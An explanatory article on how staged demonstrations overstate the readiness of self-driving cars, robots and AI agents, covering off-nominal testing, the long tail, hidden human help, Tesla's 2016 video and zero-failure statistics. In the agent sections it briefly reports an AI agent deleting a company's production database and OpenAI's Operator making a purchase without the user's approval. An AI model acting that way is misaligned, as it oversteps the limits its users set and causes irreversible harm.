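# How demonstrations in normal conditions mislead forecasts of when autonomous systems will be ready

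## What is a demonstration in normal conditions, and what does it mean for a system to be ready?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a self-driving car or software that books restaurant tables by telephone. People usually first see such a system in a demonstration, which is a showing or test whose organizers chose or controlled the conditions. The system often does worse in ordinary use, so anyone forecasting when it will be ready for daily work has to decide how much weight to give a good demonstration.

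Google's Duplex, which telephones restaurants and speaks in a humanlike voice, went from demonstration to wide release in about a year. At Google's 2018 developer conference, it stunned the audience by making a reservation in conversation with a person, as Android Authority (2019) recalled. By May 2019 it was available on many phones across the United States. Google then told the New York Times, for the article *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, that humans started about 25% of Duplex calls and intervened in about 15% of those the software started. People were therefore involved in a little over a third of all calls. The share was higher in the newspaper's own tests, where people completed three out of four successful bookings, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019).

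### Nominal conditions, off-nominal conditions and the operational domain

Aviation researchers have terms for the difference between staged demonstrations and everyday operation. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, call conditions nominal when everything follows plan and procedure, and off-nominal when something unexpected happens. Off-nominal events range from small deviations that are common in real operations to complete system failure, so they are not necessarily rare.

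The two researchers, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested cockpit displays for taxiing aircraft. In their off-nominal events, stoplights appeared on a taxiway without warning, a controller sent the aircraft to the wrong concourse, the pilot's moving map omitted an aircraft that airport surveillance had missed, and the captain's head-up display showed a wrong route. Only the head-up display error was a defect in the product under test. The other events came from outside it, but pilots using the product still had to cope with them.

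*Air Traffic Controllers' Control Strategies in the Terminal Area under Off-Nominal Conditions*, by Martin, Mercer and colleagues, reports simulations of radio failures, medical emergencies on board and go-arounds, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and circles back. Earlier studies had tested the same tools with only variations in aircraft speed.

That order of work is common and defensible, since a designer needs clean data on routine use, but off-nominal testing can get too little attention. Foyle and Hooey describe a project whose unstated aim seemed to be to show the system's benefits, and whose engineer feared that off-nominal scenarios would "contaminate" the nominal data. They recommend making 80–90% of the trials nominal and the rest off-nominal, so that participants behave like ordinary users instead of hunting for faults. A demonstration in normal conditions leaves out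 all or nearly all of the off-nominal trials. In a Chinese press report by 古月 (2026), *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, Zheng Zhongbin, an expert at a Chinese research institute, makes the same distinction for factory robots: a demonstration presents the best performance, while deployment requires a robot to meet the production line's standard in the worst conditions.

The operational domain, a separate idea, consists of the places, times, weather and tasks in which a system has permission to operate. Car engineers use the term "operational design domain". The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* follows the industry standard SAE J3016 in defining this as the operating conditions for which a vehicle or driving feature was specifically designed. According to York, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold,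 and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by bringing itself to a minimum-risk condition. A developer who cannot show this may have to shrink the domain. The international standard *Road Vehicles* treats the domain as unlimited only at level 5, the highest level of driving automation.

Off-nominal events happen inside the operational domain as well as at its edges. A van parked across a cycle lane is off-nominal, but any car permitted to drive in a city will encounter one. Snow may be outside the domain, in which case the developer only has to ensure that the car can stop safely with its passenger.

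### The four parts of readiness

A system is ready when it can do a stated job in a stated range of conditions, at a stated failure rate and with a stated amount of human help. If any of these four is left unspecified, two people can agree about everything they saw a machine do and still disagree about whether it is ready.

Suppose a wheeled robot carries restaurant meals up to a kilometre to the customer's front gate. It works in dry daylight in one flat suburb. A delivery fails if the meal arrives more than half an hour late or never. The restaurant will accept one failure in 100 deliveries, and a remote operator may take over on up to five in 100. Over 1,000 deliveries, the robot completes 952 alone, the operator rescues 40, and 8 fail. These results are within both limits, so the robot is ready. In the table, the robot stays the same and the requirement changes.

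| What changes | New requirement | What happens per 1,000 deliveries | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Carry the meal to the door of the flat, where a quarter of customers live upstairs | At least 250 fail, because the robot cannot open doors | No |
| Conditions | Work all year, including rain and darkness | 30 fail, even with the operator | No |
| Failure rate | Carry urgent medicines, with at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 8 fail | No |
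| Human help | Work without the operator | 48 fail: the original 8 and the 40 rescues | No |
| Failure rate and human help | Work without the operator for a canteen that accepts 1 failure in 20 | 48 fail | Yes |

The last row matters to a forecaster as much as the others, because relaxing a requirement can make a mediocre system ready immediately. This is one reason some systems enter service sooner than sceptics expect.

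Real robots show the same sensitivity. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeed 95% of the time when folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time on harder items such as jeans. Either figure would be misleading if it were given as the success rate for folding laundry in general. Human help is just as easy to overlook. Owners of NEO, a home robot sold by the company 1X, can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar chores. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) argues that any judgement of the robot's autonomy and cost has to take an operator's involvement into account.

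A failure rate also needs a unit and a definition of failure. The unit matters because a robot that gets 99% of single movements right will get ten in a row right only about 90% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of someone's files. When failures differ this much in severity, a requirement should give separate rates for the mild and the severe ones. The paper cites US aviation's target for catastrophic errors, which is one per billion flight hours. It also distinguishes reliability from capability, since a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits.

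### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Evidence about readiness gets stronger as the developer loses control over two things: the conditions, and the counting of failures.

| Kind of evidence | Who chooses the conditions | Who counts the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The developer, who also picks which attempt to publish | The developer; outsiders never see the failed attempts |
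| Live showing | The developer or the event's organiser | The audience, for the few attempts it watches |
| Benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) | The benchmark's authors, in advance | The scoring method, which the developer often applies |
| Trial with a human ready to step in | The developer picks the place and hours; the site supplies some surprises | Usually the developer, sometimes under a regulator's rules |
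| Limited service without that human | The developer sets the operational domain; customers, weather and passers-by do the rest | The operator, its customers and sometimes a regulator |
| General service | The users | Users, insurers, regulators and courts |

Edited video ranks lowest because the viewer does not know how many attempts were made. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid what the robot cannot yet do, and that editing can make the robot look faster. An uncut recording is better. Rivière and Denain single out an hour-long unedited film of a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at roughly a quarter of a human worker's speed.

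A live audience at least sees any failures during the demonstration, but it does not see the rehearsals. 古月 describes trade-fair robots whose smooth movements depend on fixed scripts, repeated adjustment and a setting free of interference. Public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games make it harder to show only the best attempt, and Newman saw "a lot of spectacular failures" in the videos from them. A tough contest run by an outside organiser may well be better evidence than a company's own benchmark, so the ranking holds only when other things are roughly equal.

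A film of a robot completing a chore can give little idea of how often the robot would succeed, as Figure's household robots show. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows a robot tidying a living room, and its *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two robots resetting a bedroom in two minutes. In September 2026 Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, on tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels in 30 rented homes that the robots had never entered. According to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room task, partial work earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. The robots passed 56% of the trials. Figure still chose the chores, placed the objects and counted the results, so the robots could do worse in daily use.

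A system in service meets events that nobody staged. Rivière and Denain found wheeled robots delivering food to paying customers in small zones of a few cities. The robots were generally reliable but occasionally got stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Even for the highest-ranked systems, the evidence can be indirect. Rivière and Denain found no official reliability figures for commercial underwater vehicles, and inferred a rate well above 99% because several organisations had used the vehicles for years. The inference is sensible, but long use is weak evidence that a system works without hidden human help. Duplex, for example, was in wide release when people were still making a quarter of its calls.

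Space engineers have long used an official scale of this kind, NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. It runs from level 1, where the basic principles have been observed and reported, to level 9, where the final product has worked in an actual mission. The National Academies describe the move from level 6 to level 7 as "a major step up", in which a prototype moves from a high-fidelity laboratory or simulated setting into a real aircraft, vehicle or spacecraft. Developers advance as far as level 8 by documenting test performance, and only level 9 requires results from operations. The scale suits spacecraft, which may fly once, better than delivery robots, because level 9 requires a successful mission but specifies no failure rate.

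### Forecasts and the readiness gap

A readiness forecast predicts that a system, or a kind of system, will be ready by a certain date. Without a date, the forecast can never turn out wrong. It also needs an outcome that a stranger could check, which in practice means the four parts of readiness.

Many public forecasts give a date without defining the outcome. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match human-level ability that year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. As reported, the claim doesn't specify which tasks the robots would do as well as humans, or how often. Sales forecasts are easier to check, but they measure units sold and could come true even if few of the robots worked in factories or warehouses. The market researcher Counterpoint, whom 古月 cites, counted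 about 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart manufacturing took 13% of them and warehousing and logistics 5%, while entertainment, education, research and data collection together took over 60%.

Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, came closer to defining readiness. In November 2026 Wang said there was a "relatively high probability" that 2027 would be the industry's tipping point, and had earlier set a threshold: a robot that follows spoken or written instructions to complete about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. The threshold specifies a success rate and a range of conditions, but not which tasks count or how much human help the robot may have. It is also lower than it sounds, because a robot that did nothing useful in the remaining settings would still meet it, with an overall success rate of 64%.

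The readiness gap is the difference between performance in a demonstration and performance in real use. It can be expressed as a ratio of failure rates or of success rates. The invented robot fails on 8 deliveries in 1,000 in dry daylight and on 30 in 1,000 over the whole year, so its failure rate is almost four times as high in year-round use, while its success rate falls only from 99.2% to 97%. Both comparisons are correct, but a writer can choose between them to make the gap look large or small, so readers need to know which rate is being compared. Failure rates are usually more informative for systems that rarely fail, and success rates for systems that often do. If a demonstration has no failures, the ratio of failure rates can't be calculated, because it would mean dividing by zero.

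The other way is to give the delay in years between the demonstration and the day the system meets a stated requirement. The delay depends on the requirement. Duplex took about a year to become widely available, but by May 2019 it had not yet met the requirement of making calls with no person behind them. Converting a ratio into a delay requires an estimate of how fast the failure rate is falling.

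Three fields have enough of a record to measure the gap. Self-driving cars have moved from test drives with a person at the wheel to public service without one. AI agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a program's code or managing a database. Decision-support tools for air traffic controllers make predictions or recommendations, such as when each aircraft should land, but the controller decides. The comparison is useful because the fields differ in how much harm a failure does, what the human does and how easily someone can correct a mistake. A car's error can kill before anyone reacts. Many errors by an agent require only a second attempt, although Rabanser and colleagues mention one that deleted a company's production database. A controller can disregard poor advice from a tool, but doing so adds work at a busy moment.

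## Why does success in clean conditions overstate readiness?

A system's failure rate in daily use is an average over all the situations it meets, in which common situations count for more than rare ones. To calculate it, multiply each type of situation's share of use by the failure rate in that type, and add up the results:

overall failure rate = sum over situation types of (share of use × failure rate in that type)

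Suppose a system does 95% of its work in normal conditions, where it fails 0.1% of the time, and 5% in abnormal conditions, where it fails 20% of the time. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, of which normal conditions contribute 0.095 percentage points (0.95 × 0.1%) and abnormal conditions contribute 1 point (0.05 × 20%). A demonstration in only normal conditions would show a failure rate of 0.1%, so the system fails about eleven times as often in use as in the demonstration.

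Over 90% of this system's failures happen in abnormal conditions. If its engineers eliminated every failure in normal conditions, the demonstration would become perfect, but the overall failure rate would fall only from 1.1% to 1%. Halving the failure rate in abnormal conditions would cut the overall rate to about 0.6% without changing how the demonstration looks.

The factor of eleven depends on the numbers in the example. If only 1% of the work were abnormal, the system would fail three times as often in use as in the demonstration. If 5% were abnormal but the system failed on only 2% of that work, it would fail twice as often. A forecaster needs to know how common abnormal work is and how often the system fails on it, and a demonstration in normal conditions measures neither.

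Seven causes commonly make a system look better in a demonstration than in daily use. Each can arise without intent to mislead, but a company can also exploit any of them.

| Cause | Honest form | Deceptive form |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser picks the scenarios | Engineers start with routine work, which the system has to get right first | The company avoids known weaknesses and calls the result typical |
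| Viewers see only the best attempt | The company films several takes, uses the cleanest and says so | The company hides the failed attempts |
| People prepare, watch or rescue the system unseen | A safety driver protects the public during a test | The company passes off remote control as autonomy |
| Rare situations are missing | The demonstration is too short to include them | The company cites a short run as proof of safety everywhere |
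| Errors compound over many steps | The demonstration covers one part of a long job | The company quotes the success rate per step as the rate for the whole job |
| The scoring accepts work that a user would reject | An automatic check can't measure everything a user cares about | The company picks a check that it knows to be lenient |
| The system fits the test | Engineers fix the failures they see, and they see them in tests | The company programs in the answers |

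An honest demonstration can overstate readiness as much as a dishonest one. But if viewers are told that a film took 30 attempts, they can allow for it.

### Chosen scenarios

The organiser who picks a demonstration's scenarios also sets their shares in the formula. If a robotaxi company demonstrates its cars only on wide, dry streets, those streets make up 100% of the demonstration, whatever their share of customers' trips will be.

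The shares can change again after launch, for example when a company expands to a new city. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former adviser to the US road safety agency, gives the example of a fleet that moves to a city with different buses. In March 2023 a robotaxi from the company Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise blamed a faulty model, which had predicted the position of the bus's rear using the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The model had also discarded correct data from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A demonstration among ordinary buses would not have exposed this fault.

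A demonstration can miss rare situations even when its scenarios are picked at random. If 5% of situations are abnormal, there is a 36% chance that 20 random scenarios will all be normal.

### The long tail

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, explained how even an enormous test programme can fail because of it in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. Koopman imagines a test of one billion miles, equal to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The cars at first meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the engineers then fix every kind of surprise that came up in the test. The top and bottom rows of the table are Koopman's own examples, and the middle row applies the same arithmetic to a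 case in between.

| Kinds of surprise | Miles between encounters with any one kind | Kinds seen in the test | Miles between surprises after the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | All 100 | No surprises left |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | About 630 | 2.7 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | About 1,000 | 1.01 million |

In the bottom row, the engineers make about 1,000 repairs and the cars become only 1% better, because 99,000 kinds of surprise remain. The cars meet about 1,000 surprises during the test in every row, so the way to tell which row applies is by how often the surprises repeat. With 100 kinds, each turns up about ten times, while with 100,000 kinds almost every surprise is new. A forecaster with access to a company's failure records should therefore check how many recent failures are of a kind the company had seen before.

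Koopman concluded that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by test-driving cars and fixing the failures. According to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of the argument, a car also needs to detect when it is facing something unfamiliar, so that it can stay safe even when it doesn't understand the situation.

The numbers in this argument are hypothetical, and nobody knows which row is closest to real roads. The arithmetic also assumes that each repair fixes exactly one kind of surprise. If training a car on one flooded street also prepares it for other floods, progress will be faster than in the bottom row. But some repairs fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to stop for school buses.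 Koopman suspects that bad behavior is hard to correct in systems that learn the whole driving task from data, but says the cause is still unclear.

School buses are common, and Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi mishaps happen in relatively common situations. Some of the gap between demonstration and use therefore does not come from rare events. Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, however common it is on the road.

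Familiar objects can also form unfamiliar combinations. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is instead a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. A good training set will include people, poles and stop signs, but it can't include every arrangement of them.

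How much the tail matters depends on the failure rate the job allows. Russell Ong, head of product management at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable if the requirement were 99.9%, but that traditional carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. The quoted figures have no unit, such as a trip or a mile, but whatever the unit, a system at 99.9% must still eliminate 97% of its remaining failures to reach 99.997%. If the common faults are already gone, most of those failures will be in the tail.

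### Human help that viewers do not see

Robotaxi companies handle the long tail partly with remote assistants, who work in an operations centre and help cars that are unsure what to do. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without them, except in highly constrained conditions. Using this help is legitimate if the company discloses it, but a forecaster still has to ask whether the assistants in the demonstration performed better than those in daily use will.

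When people correct some of a machine's errors, the failure rate is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. If a machine errs on 5% of jobs and an expert supervisor catches 90% of the errors, 0.5% of jobs fail. If an ordinary supervisor in daily use catches half of the same machine's errors, 2.5% of jobs fail, which is five times as many.

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives several reasons to expect this drop, drawing mostly on industrial plants but also on aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining work is therefore harder on average than before, and includes taking over when something has already gone wrong. The operator's manual skills also deteriorate because the machine does the routine work.

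Attention is another problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Many demonstrations are shorter than that, but a working shift is much longer. Operators also need time to understand what a process is doing. In plants with manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who suddenly has to take over can't prepare this way.

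Early results may also depend on skills that will disappear. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had run such processes by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A company that demonstrates a new system with its best engineers monitoring it has a similar advantage.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Suppose engineers cut the machine's error rate in the earlier example from 5% to 1%, but the supervisor, who now sees few errors, catches only 50% of them instead of 90%. Then 0.5% of jobs fail, the same as before.

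This outcome can sometimes be avoided. Bainbridge notes that where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine can shut itself down, so no human has to respond quickly. A delivery robot on a wide pavement can often stop and wait. A car sometimes can too, but IEEE Spectrum reports that stopped robotaxis have blocked roads and delayed emergency vehicles.

According to Koopman, remote help for cars depends on four conditions. The car must detect when it needs help, which is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote assistant must understand the scene, which could take tens of seconds or longer if the scene is complex. The assistant must also have enough time and control to resolve the situation, and must avoid mistakes that the car cannot correct.

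A demonstration with one car and one assistant can't test whether a company has enough assistants when many cars need help at once. Yoshida recounts in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, snarling traffic across the city. In an earlier incident, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the operations centre and trapped another driver in the resulting jam.

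### Errors over many steps

A demonstration often covers a short job, or a short part of a long one. If a system completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a job has *n* steps that must all go right, the probability of completing the job is *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, the system would complete 90% of ten-step jobs, 61% of 50-step jobs and 37% of 100-step jobs. To complete 90% of 100-step jobs, the system would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

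The formula is accurate only if any single error ruins the job, but many errors are harmless if the system or a person notices them in time. If the system makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps are left with an error, and it completes about 90% of the 100-step jobs instead of 37%. A forecaster who applies *p* to the power *n* to an agent that checks its own work can therefore be far too pessimistic.

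A system can repair an error only if it recognises the error and the error is reversible. Rabanser and colleagues asked AI agents how confident they were after each task. Recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks such as web research, though they generally were on a customer-service benchmark. Some actions are also hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval.

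The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so that an error on one step doesn't change the chance of an error on another. In practice, errors often cluster. Suppose an agent handles 99% of jobs perfectly, but in the other 1% it has to use a website that it can't read, and every step fails. Its average success rate per step is 99%, the same as before, yet it completes 99% of jobs however long they are. Clustering like this makes long jobs succeed more often than the formula predicts. They succeed less often than predicted if the agent loses track of its instructions as the job goes on, because late steps then fail more often than the early ones in a short demonstration.

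### Attempts that viewers do not see

One successful attempt proves that success is possible, which can be important. But an organiser who can keep trying can get a success from an unreliable system. A system that succeeds in one of every five attempts on average has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so a film crew with time for ten attempts will very likely record a success.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that agents capable of solving a task often failed to do so consistently.

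An agent that averages 80% may solve each task 80% of the time, or it may always solve four tasks in five and never solve the fifth. The second kind of agent is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. A test that tries each task only once cannot distinguish the two.

### Lenient scoring and fitting the test

A success rate depends on what the scorer accepts. Suppose an automatic check passes 80 of the 100 reports an agent writes because they contain the correct figures, but the client would send 20 of those 80 back as too muddled to use. Only 60 reports are useful, so the agent's failure rate is 40% instead of 20%. Automatic checks are fast, cheap and consistent, but they may look only at the end result. In the customer-service benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues also examined the full record of each conversation for broken rules, such as failing to check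 a customer's identity.

Bad scoring can also make a system look worse than it is. Earlier researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in that benchmark. Without the faulty tasks, the agents' accuracy was significantly higher. A forecaster who lowers every benchmark score by default would have made the estimate less accurate here.

Fitting the system to the test is harder to avoid, because it comes from ordinary good engineering. Engineers run the system, find a failure, fix it and run the system again. Some fixes help only on the tested route or set of tasks, so the test score rises faster than performance elsewhere.

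Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on 100 tasks each and publishes the best score. If every version has a true success rate of 70% and the results vary independently, luck alone will bring the published score to about 78%. On new tasks, that version will score about 70%.

Even the wording of an instruction can affect how well an agent performs. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning. Many models were sensitive to the rewording, although most handled simulated faults in their software tools well. A presenter who spends a week finding the phrasing that works best therefore gives the agent help that an ordinary user will not.

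Tests in unfamiliar settings, such as the 30 rented homes where Figure tried its household robot, reduce this problem, but their results can still go out of date. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in a vehicle's surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a film of a Model X that seemed to drive itself. Fortune (2023) describes nearly four minutes in which the car flawlessly navigates side streets, a highway and a parking lot, while the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel. The opening text said, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the film on Twitter with the words "no human input at all".

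Ashok Elluswamy, who worked on the film as an engineer and later became Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming in sworn testimony in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report from January 2023, gives the details. Tesla had chosen the route in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto, and the car used a 3D map of it. Drivers took over during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself, a test car hit a fence. The team needed several takes to get one without human intervention, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*.

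Tesla's reports to California give an idea of how many failures the film left out. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or because safety requires a person to take over. For 2016 Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or one every three miles. Harris observed in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that all but a handful happened over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming. If the disengagements had been randomly distributed along the road, a car would have completed a six-mile route without one about once in seven attempts, and a twelve-mile route about once in 55.

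The film therefore combined a chosen route, a selected take, a driver ready to intervene, and a system fitted to the test. In internal emails reported by Carscoops, Musk wrote, "Since this is a demo, it is fine to hardcode some of it." Hardcoding means writing fixed instructions for a particular case instead of giving the system a general ability. Musk added that production software would later replace the hardcoded parts.

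People dispute whether the film was deceptive. Electrek's *Here's the real story behind Tesla's 'staged' self-driving video* (2023) argues that it was not, because the footage was unedited and the car did drive itself, with custom software and maps. Elluswamy testified that the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could have in 2016. Musk likewise told staff that the message would be what the car "will" be able to do.

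These are good defences of a prototype demonstration, and the drive was a real achievement, if a heavily selected one. But the opening text made a different claim, which was misleading. Stumpf (2023) points out in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* that the text was in the present tense. It gave viewers the impression that the driver had no safety role, although drivers had needed to take over in test runs. Musk dictated the text, according to emails described in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023).

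Stumpf compares Tesla's film with one by the truck maker Nikola, which used a hill and camera tricks to present its truck as "in motion" when it was not moving under its own power. Nikola's film gave no evidence that the truck could drive, while Tesla's was at least evidence that the car could complete one prepared route.

In January 2023, more than six years after the film, Electrek wrote that a car straight from the dealer could now drive the same route with Tesla's newest driver-assistance software. Tesla's website still warned at the time that its driver-assistance features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

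## How much does a run without failures prove?

A delivery robot that completes 20 trips out of 20 has a measured failure rate of zero, but it may still fail often. A robot that fails on one trip in ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. Statisticians therefore ask how high the true failure rate could be before a run without failures would be surprising.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of failing, and that the result of one trial does not affect the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is then (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. By convention, statisticians often treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest failure rate that passes this test is the one for which

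(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three divides 3 by the number of trials without a failure to estimate the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For 20 clean trials it gives 15%, compared with 13.9% from the exact equation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read about operations with no recorded complications. They state it for more than 30 patients, since the approximation is rougher for small numbers.

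| Trials, all successful | 95% upper limit, exact | Rule of three | Failure rate at which a clean run is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

A robot that completes 20 trips without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, but a lower rate would explain the result better, so this upper limit is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

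Adding the upper limits for a machine's parts can overstate the risk that the whole machine will fail. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each has passed 100 trials. The upper limit on each part's failure rate is 3%, so adding the limits gives 30% for the machine. But if the parts fail independently, the correct 95% limit for the whole machine is still about 3%, because it is very unlikely that all ten parts were lucky. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also describes how the rule's pessimism compounds when analysts combine probabilities.

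A similar calculation works when there are a few failures. With one failure the limit is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. One failure in 100 trials therefore gives a limit below 5%, which is much better evidence of reliability than no failures in 20. A company that publishes a long run with a few failures may have a stronger case than a competitor that shows a short run with none.

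All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and every trial is counted. If a robot drives the same prepared route 20 times in the same weather, the 20 results may be little more informative than one.

### How many miles would a self-driving car need?

The best-known use of this calculation is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published in 2016. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Their formula is the equation above, solved for *n*:

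*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

*C* is the required confidence, here 95%, and *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R* is 99.9999989%. The formula gives 275 million failure-free miles, as does the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

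Even this is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A company whose cars had a 20% lower death rate than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that its cars were safer. If the death rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion miles. Comparing rates of less serious events would take far fewer miles, because those events are more frequent.

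| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event to match that rate | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Fleets have since driven far enough to make some of these comparisons possible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. Miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence, because the driver prevents some of the crashes, but in 2025 Waymo passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Over that distance, human drivers at the average US rates would have about 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and one death. Analysts can therefore detect a substantial difference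 in crashes or injuries. The distance is still too short to show a lower death rate, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier, with much stricter targets. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

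In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated the required testing time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

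The NASA researchers also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to repair bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the bugs that remain late in testing are those that rarely cause failures, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

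The other shortcut was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if some inputs are hard for every programmer, the two might fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times as often as independence predicts, yet 100 years of testing would probably not reveal the difference. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

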